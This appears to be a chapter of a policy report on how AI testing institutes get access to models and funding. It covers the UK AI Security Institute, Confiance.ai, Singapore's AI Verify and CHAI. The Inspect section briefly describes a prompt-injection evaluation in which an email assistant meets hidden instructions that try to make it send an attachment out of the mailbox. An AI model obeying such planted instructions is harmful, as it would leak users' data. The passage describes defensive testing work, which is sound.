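In 2026, pressure from the US government made the institute's dependence on developers a practical problem. In June, the government placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which shut out foreign users, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

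On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first letting the institute test it. The company offered the model only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed the Financial Times' report that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. That same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI classed as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. At that point, skipping the test could have been Anthropic's own choice. The Cabinet Office told reporters only that the institute was still working closely with the industry, including Anthropic.

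Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to also cover three more models that the companies had released on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this.

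The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). On 12 October the UK government confirmed that the institute would keep its early access.

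Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It was probably longer, because Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before the Telegraph's report and a pre-deployment test would have had to happen before then. The date of the White House request is not public, so Anthropic may have held the model back because of the request or in anticipation of it. Anthropic's launch announcement, which Stan quotes, mentioned "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, which makes it less likely that the company decided independently. The October reversal came too late for Mythos 5.1 to be tested before anyone used it.

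The White House had an arguable case for delaying access. The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers everyone who has not yet fixed them, so a government might reasonably want to repair its own networks first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and giving a model to specialists in an allied government is very different from releasing it publicly.

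The official also described the hold as "our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to check. In September the administration had still not published its August framework for testing models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The institute's early test of Astra fits the policy only if US agencies had tested it first.

### How much goodwill is worth

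The 2026 interruption showed another weakness in the institute's dependence on companies, which is that a foreign government can cut off access even when the company and the institute have no dispute. The institute could not use its $80 million a year to buy access to an unreleased model that the White House had asked the developer to withhold.

Lobbying by a cabinet minister helped restore the institute's access, but it also creates new obligations. If access depends on good relations between London and Washington, a report that embarrasses an American company may damage them, and a minister who fought for access might prefer to avoid that. Nothing in the public record shows that this has happened. Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings about Mythos 5 only eleven days after the government confirmed that access was back.

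These events also have a more reassuring reading. The hold lasted only weeks, and everyone involved had something to lose from it. The companies get free expert testing, and the institute has found flaws that they would want to fix. Narayan was still careful when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last. In remarks that Stan quotes, Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

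Without early access, the institute could still do useful work. It could test commercial models on the day they go on sale, like any customer, and study models whose developers publish the weights. Having the weights also lets researchers look inside a model, which the institute's arrangements with developers have not usually allowed. On hacking tasks, however, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed only about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of half a year might be tolerable for writing guidance or building tools, but it would make the work nearly useless for warning a government about a model before its release.

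### Should Parliament create a right of access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this. The government has hinted at new laws but has not proposed one that would give the institute this power. Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the day the government confirmed that access had returned. The amendments that Butcher describes would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, which is a separate matter from testing models.

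Suppose a law required every developer that sells an advanced model in Britain to give the institute access 30 days before launch. A company facing a polite request from the White House could then answer that British law left it no choice. The law would also treat rivals alike, whereas under the voluntary system a company that cooperates risks delay and bad publicity that a competitor can avoid by declining. Under such a law, the institute could also publish an unwelcome result without worrying about losing access to that company's next model.

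The main difficulty is that the most important developers are American. The press accounts mostly describe the September hold as a request, but in June the US government used export restrictions, which a company has to obey. A developer could not obey both a British duty to share a model and an American law against sharing it, and it might keep the model out of Britain. The hypothetical law would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that began the affair, because Anthropic was not selling it in Britain. Google DeepMind would be the easiest company to compel because its headquarters are in London, so a law meant to treat companies equally might weigh most heavily on it.

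Legal compulsion might also produce less access than voluntary cooperation does. A law can require "access to the model", but it is harder to write a rule that secures a version without safeguards, an early look at an unfinished system, or time with the engineers who built it. Companies might also be less candid, as Araujo and colleagues' case for keeping testers and regulators apart suggests. But a legal right can be held in reserve for when voluntary access fails, which weakens this objection. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, including their source code, when it checks compliance or investigates serious risks. Comparing what the Commission obtains with what the British institute gets by asking would provide better evidence than either side has now.

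A right to hold a model's weights would also increase the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, in remarks that Butcher quotes. Each government copy would be another target. That is a reason against collecting weights, but not against testing a model on the developer's own computers. A reserve power limited to such tests, with a fixed period of notice, would have given the institute more bargaining power in September with fairly few drawbacks. It would not have overcome an export ban, because only an agreement with Washington could do that.

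### Inspect: a tool that needs no secrets

Some of the institute's most useful work does not depend on privileged access. In May 2024, the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which anyone can download for free and modify.

An Inspect test has three main parts. For the invented email assistant, the "dataset" would be the 200 emails with hidden instructions. The "solver" is the procedure that gives each email to the model, lets it use its mail tools in a sealed-off environment, and records what it does. The "scorer" checks whether the attachment left the mailbox. To test a rival's model, the user changes one setting and runs the same emails again. Inspect keeps a log of every attempt, so a second laboratory can see why an attempt counted as a failure and decide whether it agrees.

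Universities and companies both tend to neglect this tedious middle stage of translation. Without shared software, each group writes its own code for connecting to models and counting failures, and small differences in that code can make two scores impossible to compare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, and that AI safety non-profits have adopted the institute's tools. They hope Inspect could become the standard for AI developers and assurance firms, which implies that it is not yet. The evidence of adoption is therefore better for professional testers than for the ordinary businesses that a translational institute ultimately wants to reach.

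A firm can use Inspect without disclosing anything because it runs the software on its own computers and keeps the results. It does not have to join a consortium or sign an agreement. A bank could test a customer-service chatbot, find that it leaks account details, and fix it without telling the institute or anyone else. Publishing the code also protects the institute's independence, since anyone who suspects that a scorer favours a particular company can read its code.

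The drawback of this convenience is that the institute never hears about the bank's chatbot, so it can't warn other banks or add the failure to its tests. Users of open-source software often report bugs and contribute code, which gives its makers some information, but they have no reason to report embarrassing incidents. Inspect also can't stop a company from running a test five times and advertising the best result, so a customer who wants a trustworthy score still needs someone independent to run the test.

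The government would like British firms to sell that service. In 2025 it published a roadmap for "trusted third-party" AI assurance, along with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new techniques. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the sector already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that, by the roadmap's estimate, it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That would be remarkable growth, and the estimate is best read as an ambition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to define what government buyers should require of assurance firms, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, to certify the firms that qualify.

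That plan would help turn research into practice because it connects a test to a purchasing rule, but it would not settle who pays. An assurance firm paid by the companies it examines has a reason to please them, and certifying its competence would not change that. The plan would also extend the institute's role beyond research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge would need a political decision.

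### The Alignment Project: who pays

Companies help fund the institute's work through the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million from backers that included British research agencies, a Canadian government institute, charities, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. It pools sponsors' money so that no grant comes from a single one.

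In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the fund to more than £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. The announcement gives no figure for Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS or the government, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the £27 million comes from taxpayers and how much from companies whose models the institute tests.

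If OpenAI left, the fund would shrink by a fifth but continue, whereas the institute's testers could not get OpenAI's next model from anyone else. The gift is delicate because a company that gives the fund millions of pounds also decides whether the testers see its models early, and the institute's staff know this.

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research, said the company contributed because progress needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", and added that the project "complements our internal alignment work". There is no reason to doubt either remark. OpenAI gets research it can use without hiring the researchers, some credit for public spirit, and early contact with people it may want to recruit. Other companies get the published results too, which makes alignment a good candidate for precompetitive research.

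### Who chooses the projects

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the practical use of its results and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The institute then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

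At most one application in eight passed the first cut, while about three in five of the shortlisted proposals went on to win funding. So the institute's staff made most of the decisions, and the experts chose among proposals that the staff had already picked and helped to improve. This is a normal way to run a grant programme, and it keeps the funders out of the decisions as long as the staff don't try to please them. But the kind of research the fund supports depends on what the institute considers relevant.

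The fund's priority questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both questions are important, and AI companies want them answered. A study of how a funder's current products harm their users, or of whether companies should slow down, would fit the fund less well. This does not show that the companies asked for these priorities, because an institute concerned with security would probably have chosen much the same ones by itself.

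OpenAI is very unlikely to have shaped the first round. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the institute planned to decide by 19 November, according to the UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI's support became public three months after the planned decision date, whereas Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start. A second round was due to open in summer 2026, and its choice of topics would be a fairer test of whether the larger companies' arrival changed anything.

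### What the funders may ask for

The grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million. The published rules give little detail on funders' rights, and two provisions weaken the pooling of funders' money. The call for applications allows the coalition's partners to "consider funding higher value projects", which seems to let a single backer support a large project directly. It also applies additional, unlisted terms to applications from businesses "according to the requirements of our coalition of funding partners". These could range from routine accounting rules to a claim on a start-up's inventions.

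The same document offers successful applicants investment from private funders for commercial alignment products. Some of the backers are investors, so the fund may give them an early look at promising young companies. This could help a good method reach customers, but it also gives those investors a financial interest in which proposals succeed, so it would be sensible to keep them out of the selection.

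A firewall, meaning a rule that keeps funders out of choosing, supervising, reviewing or publishing research, would address most of these concerns. The institute's selection process already partly resembles one, because its staff and reviewers choose the projects. But neither the call for applications nor the announcement of the awards includes an explicit rule against funders taking part, or a promise that researchers may publish whatever they find. City AM raised the question of independence when the fund opened, and a page of published rules would have done much to answer it.

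The advisers' connections raise similar questions. The Alignment Project's expert advisers have the job of guiding its "direction and research focus". One of them, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant in the first round. AISI listed it first among its three examples of funded work. Another, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. A third, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, according to the company.

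None of this shows that anyone behaved badly. The advisers guide the project's direction, but the institute says its staff, the reviewers and the moderation board decide on grants. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, and LawZero's proposal may well have won on its merits. The field is small, and a board with no connections to companies or applicants would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. A rule on when advisers must withdraw from a decision is therefore more useful than a ban on connected advisers. The announcements give no such rule, so an unsuccessful applicant has to trust that the process was fair.

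### Depending on donated computing

Alignment researchers often need to train or run large models, and few universities can afford the computers. The project therefore gives its grant-holders time on AWS machines, which the call for applications describes as "beyond typical academic reach". This computing time may be worth more to many teams than the grant money.

Donated computing is harder to pool than cash. The institute can combine money from OpenAI with money from a charity, but computing time from AWS has to be used on AWS. A research group cannot use it to pay a student or take it to a cheaper supplier. If the donor stopped giving in the middle of a long experiment, the group might have to rewrite its software or abandon the work, whereas losing a cash donor would not make the remaining money less useful. Donors can also value computing time at its list price, which may be much more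 than it costs them to provide.

The most natural protection is to get computing from more than one supplier, or to keep enough cash in reserve to finish projects if a donor withdraws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should not become a research funder at all, because its technical staff are scarce and should concentrate on work that nobody else can do. The institute already has 60 projects to support.

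Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a much larger gift to British research on 15 October 2026. It will give $50 million of computing for AI safety each year for five years, $250 million in total, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) in Imperial College London's student newspaper. At recent exchange rates, one year's instalment is worth more than the whole Alignment Project and more than half of the institute's annual budget.

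Researchers will use the computing through British members of Nvidia's cloud partner network, companies that rent out its chips. The press release, which Carrillo quotes, gives the purpose as "agentic safety and security research across the UK". Beneficiaries include Imperial, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, and the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded. Nvidia is not on the Alignment Project's list of backers, so this seems to be a separate arrangement.

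Carrillo does not say which body will allocate the computing, and Imperial did not say which projects or departments would receive it. Some recipients were already named when the gift arrived, so Nvidia probably agreed part of the allocation with the laboratories directly, without an open competition like the Alignment Project's. If so, researchers elsewhere in Britain have no obvious place to apply.

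Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so it has less at stake than OpenAI or Anthropic in whether a particular model passes a test. It has a more direct interest in research on controlling AI by tracking chips or limiting their sale. A gift for research on AI agents does not obviously cover that work. An independent panel that controlled the computing could still fund it, but Nvidia would be less likely to choose it.

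## Confiance.ai in France and AI Verify in Singapore: methods built on firms' own problems

The British and American institutes test the most advanced models, so they depend on a handful of developers. France and Singapore have also backed programmes for a much larger group of companies that put AI into cars, aircraft, banks and hospitals. Most of these companies have practical problems, such as convincing a safety inspector that a model is reliable, rather than a secret model that the whole field wants to examine. They can describe these problems without revealing much about their products.

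Confiance.ai, a French research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024, used problems of this kind to develop an engineering method. AI Verify is a set of free testing tools that Singapore's government launched in 2022. The foundation that looks after the tools also pairs companies with outside testers.

### Nine companies, four research bodies and €45 million

The French government announced Confiance.ai in July 2021 as part of a "Grand Défi" (a public investment scheme for disruptive technology) on the security, reliability and certification of AI systems. *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021) gives the aim as building tools to guarantee trust in products and services that contain AI. The organisers planned four years of work at Paris-Saclay and Toulouse on a budget of €45 million. The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*.

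CEA-List, a French public research institute, names 13 founding members of Confiance.ai. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were research bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and IRT SystemX, a technological research institute that led the programme. Nearly 50 partners eventually took part.

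The French government and large industrial companies shared the cost, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association, which took over the results. It is unclear how they divided it. The announced staffing was more than 300 full-time equivalents. If 300 people had worked for all four years, the €45 million budget would come to about €37,500 per person per year, too little to employ an engineer in France. So either the staffing figure means 300 person-years in total, at a more plausible €150,000 each, or the partners paid many of the staff from outside the budget. In the second case, industry may have contributed much more than its share of the €45 million.

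Few of the companies compete with each other, which was an advantage in a partnership. Air Liquide sells industrial gases, Naval Group builds warships and Renault builds cars, so Renault loses little if Naval Group learns where Renault's AI goes wrong. Atos and Sopra Steria were exceptions, since both sell computer services. Some members also supplied others. Safran makes engines for Airbus aircraft and Valeo sells parts to Renault, and a supplier may not want to show its failure rate to a customer who is about to renegotiate a price. Still, failures were much easier to discuss in this group than in the American consortium, which brought together the leading AI developers. A new institute could copy the arrangement by recruiting companies that share a technical problem but sell in different markets.

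### From a worn turbine blade to a shared method

The programme's main product was a method for engineers, with a catalogue of supporting tools. According to IRT SystemX, the method covers a system's whole life, from specification and design to assessment and operation. It deals with whether a model still works when conditions change (robustness), why it gave a particular answer (explainability) and how far its answer might be wrong (uncertainty quantification).

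According to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, the partners tried the method on industrial problems including predictive maintenance, in which a model forecasts when a part will wear out. An engine maker, for example, might use a model to forecast the remaining life of a turbine blade from temperatures and vibrations. Its engineers would begin by writing down which engines and conditions the model must handle, and how much worse a late warning is than an early one.

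A forecast of "400 hours" is not much use without an estimate of its error, so the engineers make the model give a range, say 350 to 450 hours, that should contain the blade's true life nine times out of ten. They check the ranges against 1,000 blades that have already worn out. If only 820 fall inside, the ranges are too narrow, and the engineers widen them until about 900 do. They repeat the check on blades that weren't used to set the ranges, and again once the engines are in service, because a dustier route may change how blades wear.

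Almost nothing in that procedure is specific to engines. The programme could publish the steps and the code, with made-up sensor readings for practice, and a gas company could use them on its pumps. The engine maker would have to show its partners the format of its data, the cost of a late warning and enough real examples to reproduce the problem. It could keep private its full sensor records, the trained model and the number of blades that failed early, most of which would be of no use to the gas company. The difficult part is sharing the examples of failure, which the partners need because a method tested only on clean data may not work on a real engine.

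On 7 March 2024 the founding members presented the method and the catalogue as a "digital common good", which CEA-List describes as built on numerous open-source components. A catalogue can list a tool without releasing its code, so outsiders may have received less than the partners did, and they certainly received it later. The partners had planned a first version with more than 20 components for the end of 2021. If it arrived on time and stayed inside the programme, they had a head start of more than two years with tools built around problems like their own. That seems a fair return for the money and engineers they contributed, and it did not require keeping the method secret permanently.

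The release was also meant to help French companies keep their technological lead, but a German carmaker can read the method as easily as Renault can. The French companies' lasting advantage is more likely to be the engineers who spent three years working on it.

### When the state money stopped

Engineering tools go out of date, and a research budget does not pay for their upkeep after the research ends. In March 2024 the programme announced that a foundation would preserve and spread the results. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that SystemX founded with large industrial companies, took on that job in 2025. Its first portfolio was Confiance.ai's results, published as open source, which its members are supposed to keep current. According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, companies of any size, laboratories, regulators and certification bodies can join.

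According to IRT SystemX's *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025), the association is responsible for preserving and sharing the old results, while new SystemX projects cover generative AI, cybersecurity and systems that combine AI with physical knowledge. One of these projects, CSIA, will run for 48 months and work through about ten industrial use cases, as IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* explains.

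CSIA began with six industrial partners, including four of Confiance.ai's nine founding companies (Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales). The other five founders, Airbus, Renault, Air Liquide, Atos and Valeo, did not join at launch. They may be supporting the association, or may already have what they needed, but their absence should worry anyone who expects industry to take over funding when a state programme ends. Maintenance is probably harder to fund than research, since a company will more readily pay to have its own problem studied than to maintain tools that others use free of charge.

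### Who votes in Singapore's foundation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency, has backed AI Verify from the start. It developed the toolkit with the country's data protection commission and launched a trial version in May 2022. In June 2023, IMDA released the code to the public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to run the project.

Organisations can join the AI Verify Foundation as premier or general members. Each premier member appoints one person to the governing committee, where general members have no seat, and only those appointees can vote. Under the foundation's charter, the committee guides strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap, so a premier member has a say in which tools the foundation builds. The charter sets no membership fee and leaves each member's obligations to a separate agreement.

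AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: IMDA, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. The committee needs two-thirds of the premier members' representatives, or six people, for a quorum and decides by majority vote, so four votes can be enough. Because IBM owns Red Hat, its corporate group has two votes, while IMDA, the government agency, has one.

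The companies could outvote the state by eight to one, but they have much less power than that suggests because premier members do not own the foundation. Under the charter, they have none of the rights that company law gives to members, and much of the committee's job is to offer "guidance". IMDA, as the parent, could presumably refuse to follow a vote it disliked. Outsiders might never hear of such a dispute, since the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. It is reasonable to give companies influence over a roadmap while the state keeps ownership, but the committee could still publish its minutes under that arrangement.

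The committee's composition is a bigger weakness. Seven of the nine premier members sell computing, software or AI, and Resaro sells AI testing. No bank, hospital or airline has a vote, although they need the tools most. The bank DBS and Singapore Airlines were general members when the foundation opened, according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). The committee's chair can appoint additional representatives, but they cannot vote either.

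### Testing without handing over the model

Suppose a bank wants to check a model that approves loans. It installs the AI Verify toolkit on its own computers and either loads the model as a file or connects the toolkit to the server where the model already runs, an option available for models that use tabular data, as this one does. The bank also supplies past applications with known outcomes. The toolkit runs the model on these and tests its outputs for fairness, robustness and explainability, without examining its internal workings. Staff also work through 85 criteria in 11 checklists, on subjects such as data governance and human oversight. The software then combines the test results and checklist answers into a report.

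The model and the customers' records stay inside the bank, which decides who reads the report. IMDA receives nothing unless the bank sends it. The code, like that of Britain's Inspect, is free to use and modify, and under the foundation's charter, members keep the rights to anything they build with it.

This arrangement removes most of a company's reasons to refuse, but it also weakens the report as evidence, because a customer cannot tell whether the bank tested the model it actually uses. The usual remedy, short of secure computing on hidden data, is to give an outside tester access.

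The toolkit handles models that classify things or predict numbers, using tables or images. In May 2024, the foundation released a second tool, Project Moonshot, for chatbots and other applications of large language models. It tests an application with sets of exam-style questions and with attacks designed to find weaknesses. Running the tests on a company's own premises protects its data less here, because many companies rent their language model from an outside vendor and already send data to that vendor.

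### Seventeen pairings

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. Unlike the toolkit's users, participants could not test their own applications. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the testers had to examine the whole application instead of just the underlying model. The foundation made this last rule because a hospital's system, for example, can fail in ways unrelated to the model, such as by retrieving the wrong patient's file. The rule also meant that the pilot did not rank the language models of Google, Microsoft and other vendors on the governing committee.

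By May 2025 the pilot had matched 17 deployers with 16 testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Twelve of the applications were for the deployers' own staff and five were for customers or the public. The applications included a scam checker, a tool for screening job candidates, an airport chatbot and a coding assistant. AI Verify Foundation listed one deployer, whose application gave investment insights to bankers, only as "Confidential".

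Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, brought an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends next steps under US guidelines. SoftServe, a technology consultancy, tested whether the summaries were accurate and whether the advice was safe and followed the guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) draws lessons that other hospitals could use. Doctors can check a recommendation more easily if the application shows the source text behind it, and the system can automatically send cases with low confidence scores to a person.

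The pilot's findings are mostly about how to test. Off-the-shelf benchmarks were rarely useful, except for checking whether public-facing systems produced harmful content. Most participants had to create test data for their own application because nobody had a suitable set. Testers graded the answers mainly with human reviewers or a second language model. The foundation concluded that human review alone would be too slow for large numbers of answers, but that people must check the model's grading.

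A made-up example shows why the checking matters. Of 1,000 medical summaries, 20 contain a dangerous mistake. A language model acting as judge flags 15 of those, along with 50 sound summaries. Doctors then read 65 summaries instead of 1,000, but they miss five dangerous ones. The hospital would learn about those five only if doctors also graded a sample of the summaries the judge had passed.

The finding about benchmarks is probably the most useful one for designing an institute. If a central body builds one large standard test for everyone, few companies may be able to use it. Written advice on how to create test data, choose a threshold and check an automated judge would transfer more easily between a hospital and a bank.

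### Publishing the method and keeping the score

The foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Participants must publish the application's purpose and general architecture, the risks they considered, the tests and metrics they used, the threshold for a good result, the difficulties they met and the effort involved. They do not have to publish the results, which stay with the deployer and the tester. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that even IMDA does not see the results unless a participant asks to share them and the agency agrees. Singapore's regulators may observe, but a participant can keep them out.

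AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) reveals little about the architecture of an application that helps Standard Chartered's bankers write emails to clients. It describes a language module, a gateway that secures the traffic, a layer that brings in client information and the bank's market views, and a screen for the banker. A rival bank could have guessed most of that, and would learn more from reading how PwC, the tester, decided whether an email was good enough.

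This division suits precompetitive research well, because the tests are shared and no company has to make its failures public. But the foundation, like the makers of Inspect, hears little about failures and so can't warn other users. It could ask for anonymous failure reports, though some companies might then choose not to take part.

The foundation charges nothing for introductions or advice. Testers may charge the deployer, and in 2025 the foundation and IMDA were working towards paying part of that fee, with preference for testing done in Singapore. Some testers worked for free in the pilot, but according to the rules they may now want to "drive commercial outcomes". A firm that does its first test for free in the hope of being hired again has an incentive to report favourable findings.

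### Members and users

Both programmes attracted many participants. Confiance.ai had nearly 50 partners, and the AI Verify Foundation grew from more than 60 general members at its launch to 200 member organisations by May 2025. However, joining is easy and shows little about whether anyone uses the tools. For AI Verify, we can compare counts for kinds of participation that required different amounts of effort.

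| Evidence for AI Verify | Number | What the organisation had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies interested in the first toolkit by June 2023 | More than 50 | Show interest |
| Member organisations by May 2025 | 200 | Join |
| Applications tested by May 2026 | 30 | Let a tester examine a real application |
| Deployers that came back with another test | 3 | Go through it again |

The figure of 30 comes from AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), which credits all 30 to the Sandbox and presents 13 new case studies. The total almost certainly includes the pilot's 17 applications. The pilot tested those 17 in about three months, while its permanent successor managed 13 in its first ten months. The slower pace is partly deliberate, because the Sandbox accepts only applications that would teach the foundation something new. Companies may also be less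 keen now that the testing is no longer free.

The three returning deployers are better evidence of demand than the 200 members, because they knew how much work testing took and did it again, though three is a small number. Changi General Hospital came back with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines, and chose Guardrails AI as its tester. The technology company NCS returned with a careers assistant after testing a coding assistant in the pilot. Fourtitude had a customer service chatbot tested in 2025 and a multilingual customer support chatbot tested by a different firm in 2026.

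Use of the free software is harder to count because companies can download it without telling anyone. AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* describes IBM's trial of the framework on credit risk, but IBM is a premier member and has a reason to be seen using it. A Dutch government team is a more persuasive example. MinBZK's *AMT-0005 Add support to run technical tests via AI Verify* records the team's decision to run AI Verify's tests inside its own software. The team liked having ready-made tests for fairness and explanation and expected to benefit from new ones. It chose them despite noting that it would depend on the data formats AI Verify supports and could not control what each test reported. The document records only a plan, so it does not show how many Dutch agencies have run the tests.

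The strongest evidence for Confiance.ai's method is that the partners tried it on their own industrial problems. This is a real test of usefulness, but the companies that helped build a method are also the most likely to use it. It would be better evidence if a manufacturer outside the programme got a product certified with the method's help.

### Can a company pick the tests it will pass?

A user of AI Verify's toolkit begins by designing the report, and that design determines which tests the software runs, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. A company could therefore leave out a test it expected to fail.

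It can do so without lying. Suppose the bank's loan model approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. If 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay and 400 of 1,000 in another, the model approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. A test that compares approval rates finds a gap of 20 percentage points, but a test that looks only at people who would repay finds no gap, because the model approves all of them. Experts disagree about which measure is right for lending, so a bank that reports only the second can defend its choice. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* describes a "fairness tree" that helps users select a measure, but the bank still answers the tree's questions.

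At the launch of AI Verify, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) said in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that the toolkit does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe. It checks a company's own claims, and self-testing gives companies "a common basis to declare results" while respecting their commercial needs. The toolkit includes standard report templates that fix the tests in advance. If a customer insists on a complete template, the supplier has much less room to choose tests, but nothing obliges the supplier to use a template.

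The Sandbox goes further by requiring an outside tester and publishing the design of the tests. Readers can see whether a hospital checked for dangerous advice and what threshold it set. The AI Verify Foundation also invites participants to explain which parts of the Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary testing guide, they considered irrelevant and why. These safeguards are useful, but deployers choose their testers through what the foundation calls "commercial discussions", and the results are private, so a company that dislikes one tester's findings can hire another next time.

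Customers also cannot assume that two testers would agree. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system, which implies that they could not yet count on this. Different firms tested Fourtitude's two chatbots, which may be versions of the same product. If so, comparing the results would have been a good check on whether testers agree, but the results are confidential.

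Participants also asked for accreditation of testers, and the foundation has now accredited its first group, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*. Each accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation charges testers no fee, so it does not earn more by approving more of them. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation would let firms prove that "there is independence". The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical competence, track record, finances, capacity, the scope of the business and a commitment to do business in Singapore. They do not quite support Lee-Madan's claim, because none deals with how much of a tester's income comes from the company it is examining.

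The foundation has its own conflict of interest because Resaro, one of the firms that showed interest in accreditation, votes on the governing committee of the body that grants it. There is no sign that Resaro received special treatment, and a testing firm's advice on testing standards is useful. The foundation could keep that advice and still bar testing firms from any decision about accreditation.

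France relies more on formal standards. SystemX helped to develop European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components, and if a standard prescribes the test, a manufacturer cannot swap it for an easier one. The argument over which test to use then moves to the committee that writes the standard, where large companies can afford to send people. Writing a standard also takes much longer, and one written for a turbine model will not help a hospital test a chatbot.

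Buyers could act sooner by writing the tests into their purchasing requirements. A public hospital group could also choose the tester itself and require the full results before it signs a contract. The supplier could still keep its model on its own computers.

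## The Coalition for Health AI and its abandoned assurance laboratories

American hospitals buy AI products that read scans, predict heart failure and take notes, but they often cannot tell whether a product will work on their own patients. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit, planned a national network of laboratories that would test such products before hospitals bought them. Its founders included famous hospitals and large technology companies, and federal officials sat on its board. CHAI gave up the plan in early 2025 without having certified any laboratories.

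### A Consumer Reports for medical AI

According to Bailey (2024), in *An AI Healthcare Coalition Suggests a Better Way of Regulating AI*, CHAI grew out of discussions that began around 2021 between academics at Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford and the technology companies Google and Microsoft. Its leaders set out their plan in a medical journal article, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024). They argued that there was plenty of guidance on good medical AI but no national means of applying it to actual products. Two of the nine authors were federal officials: Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

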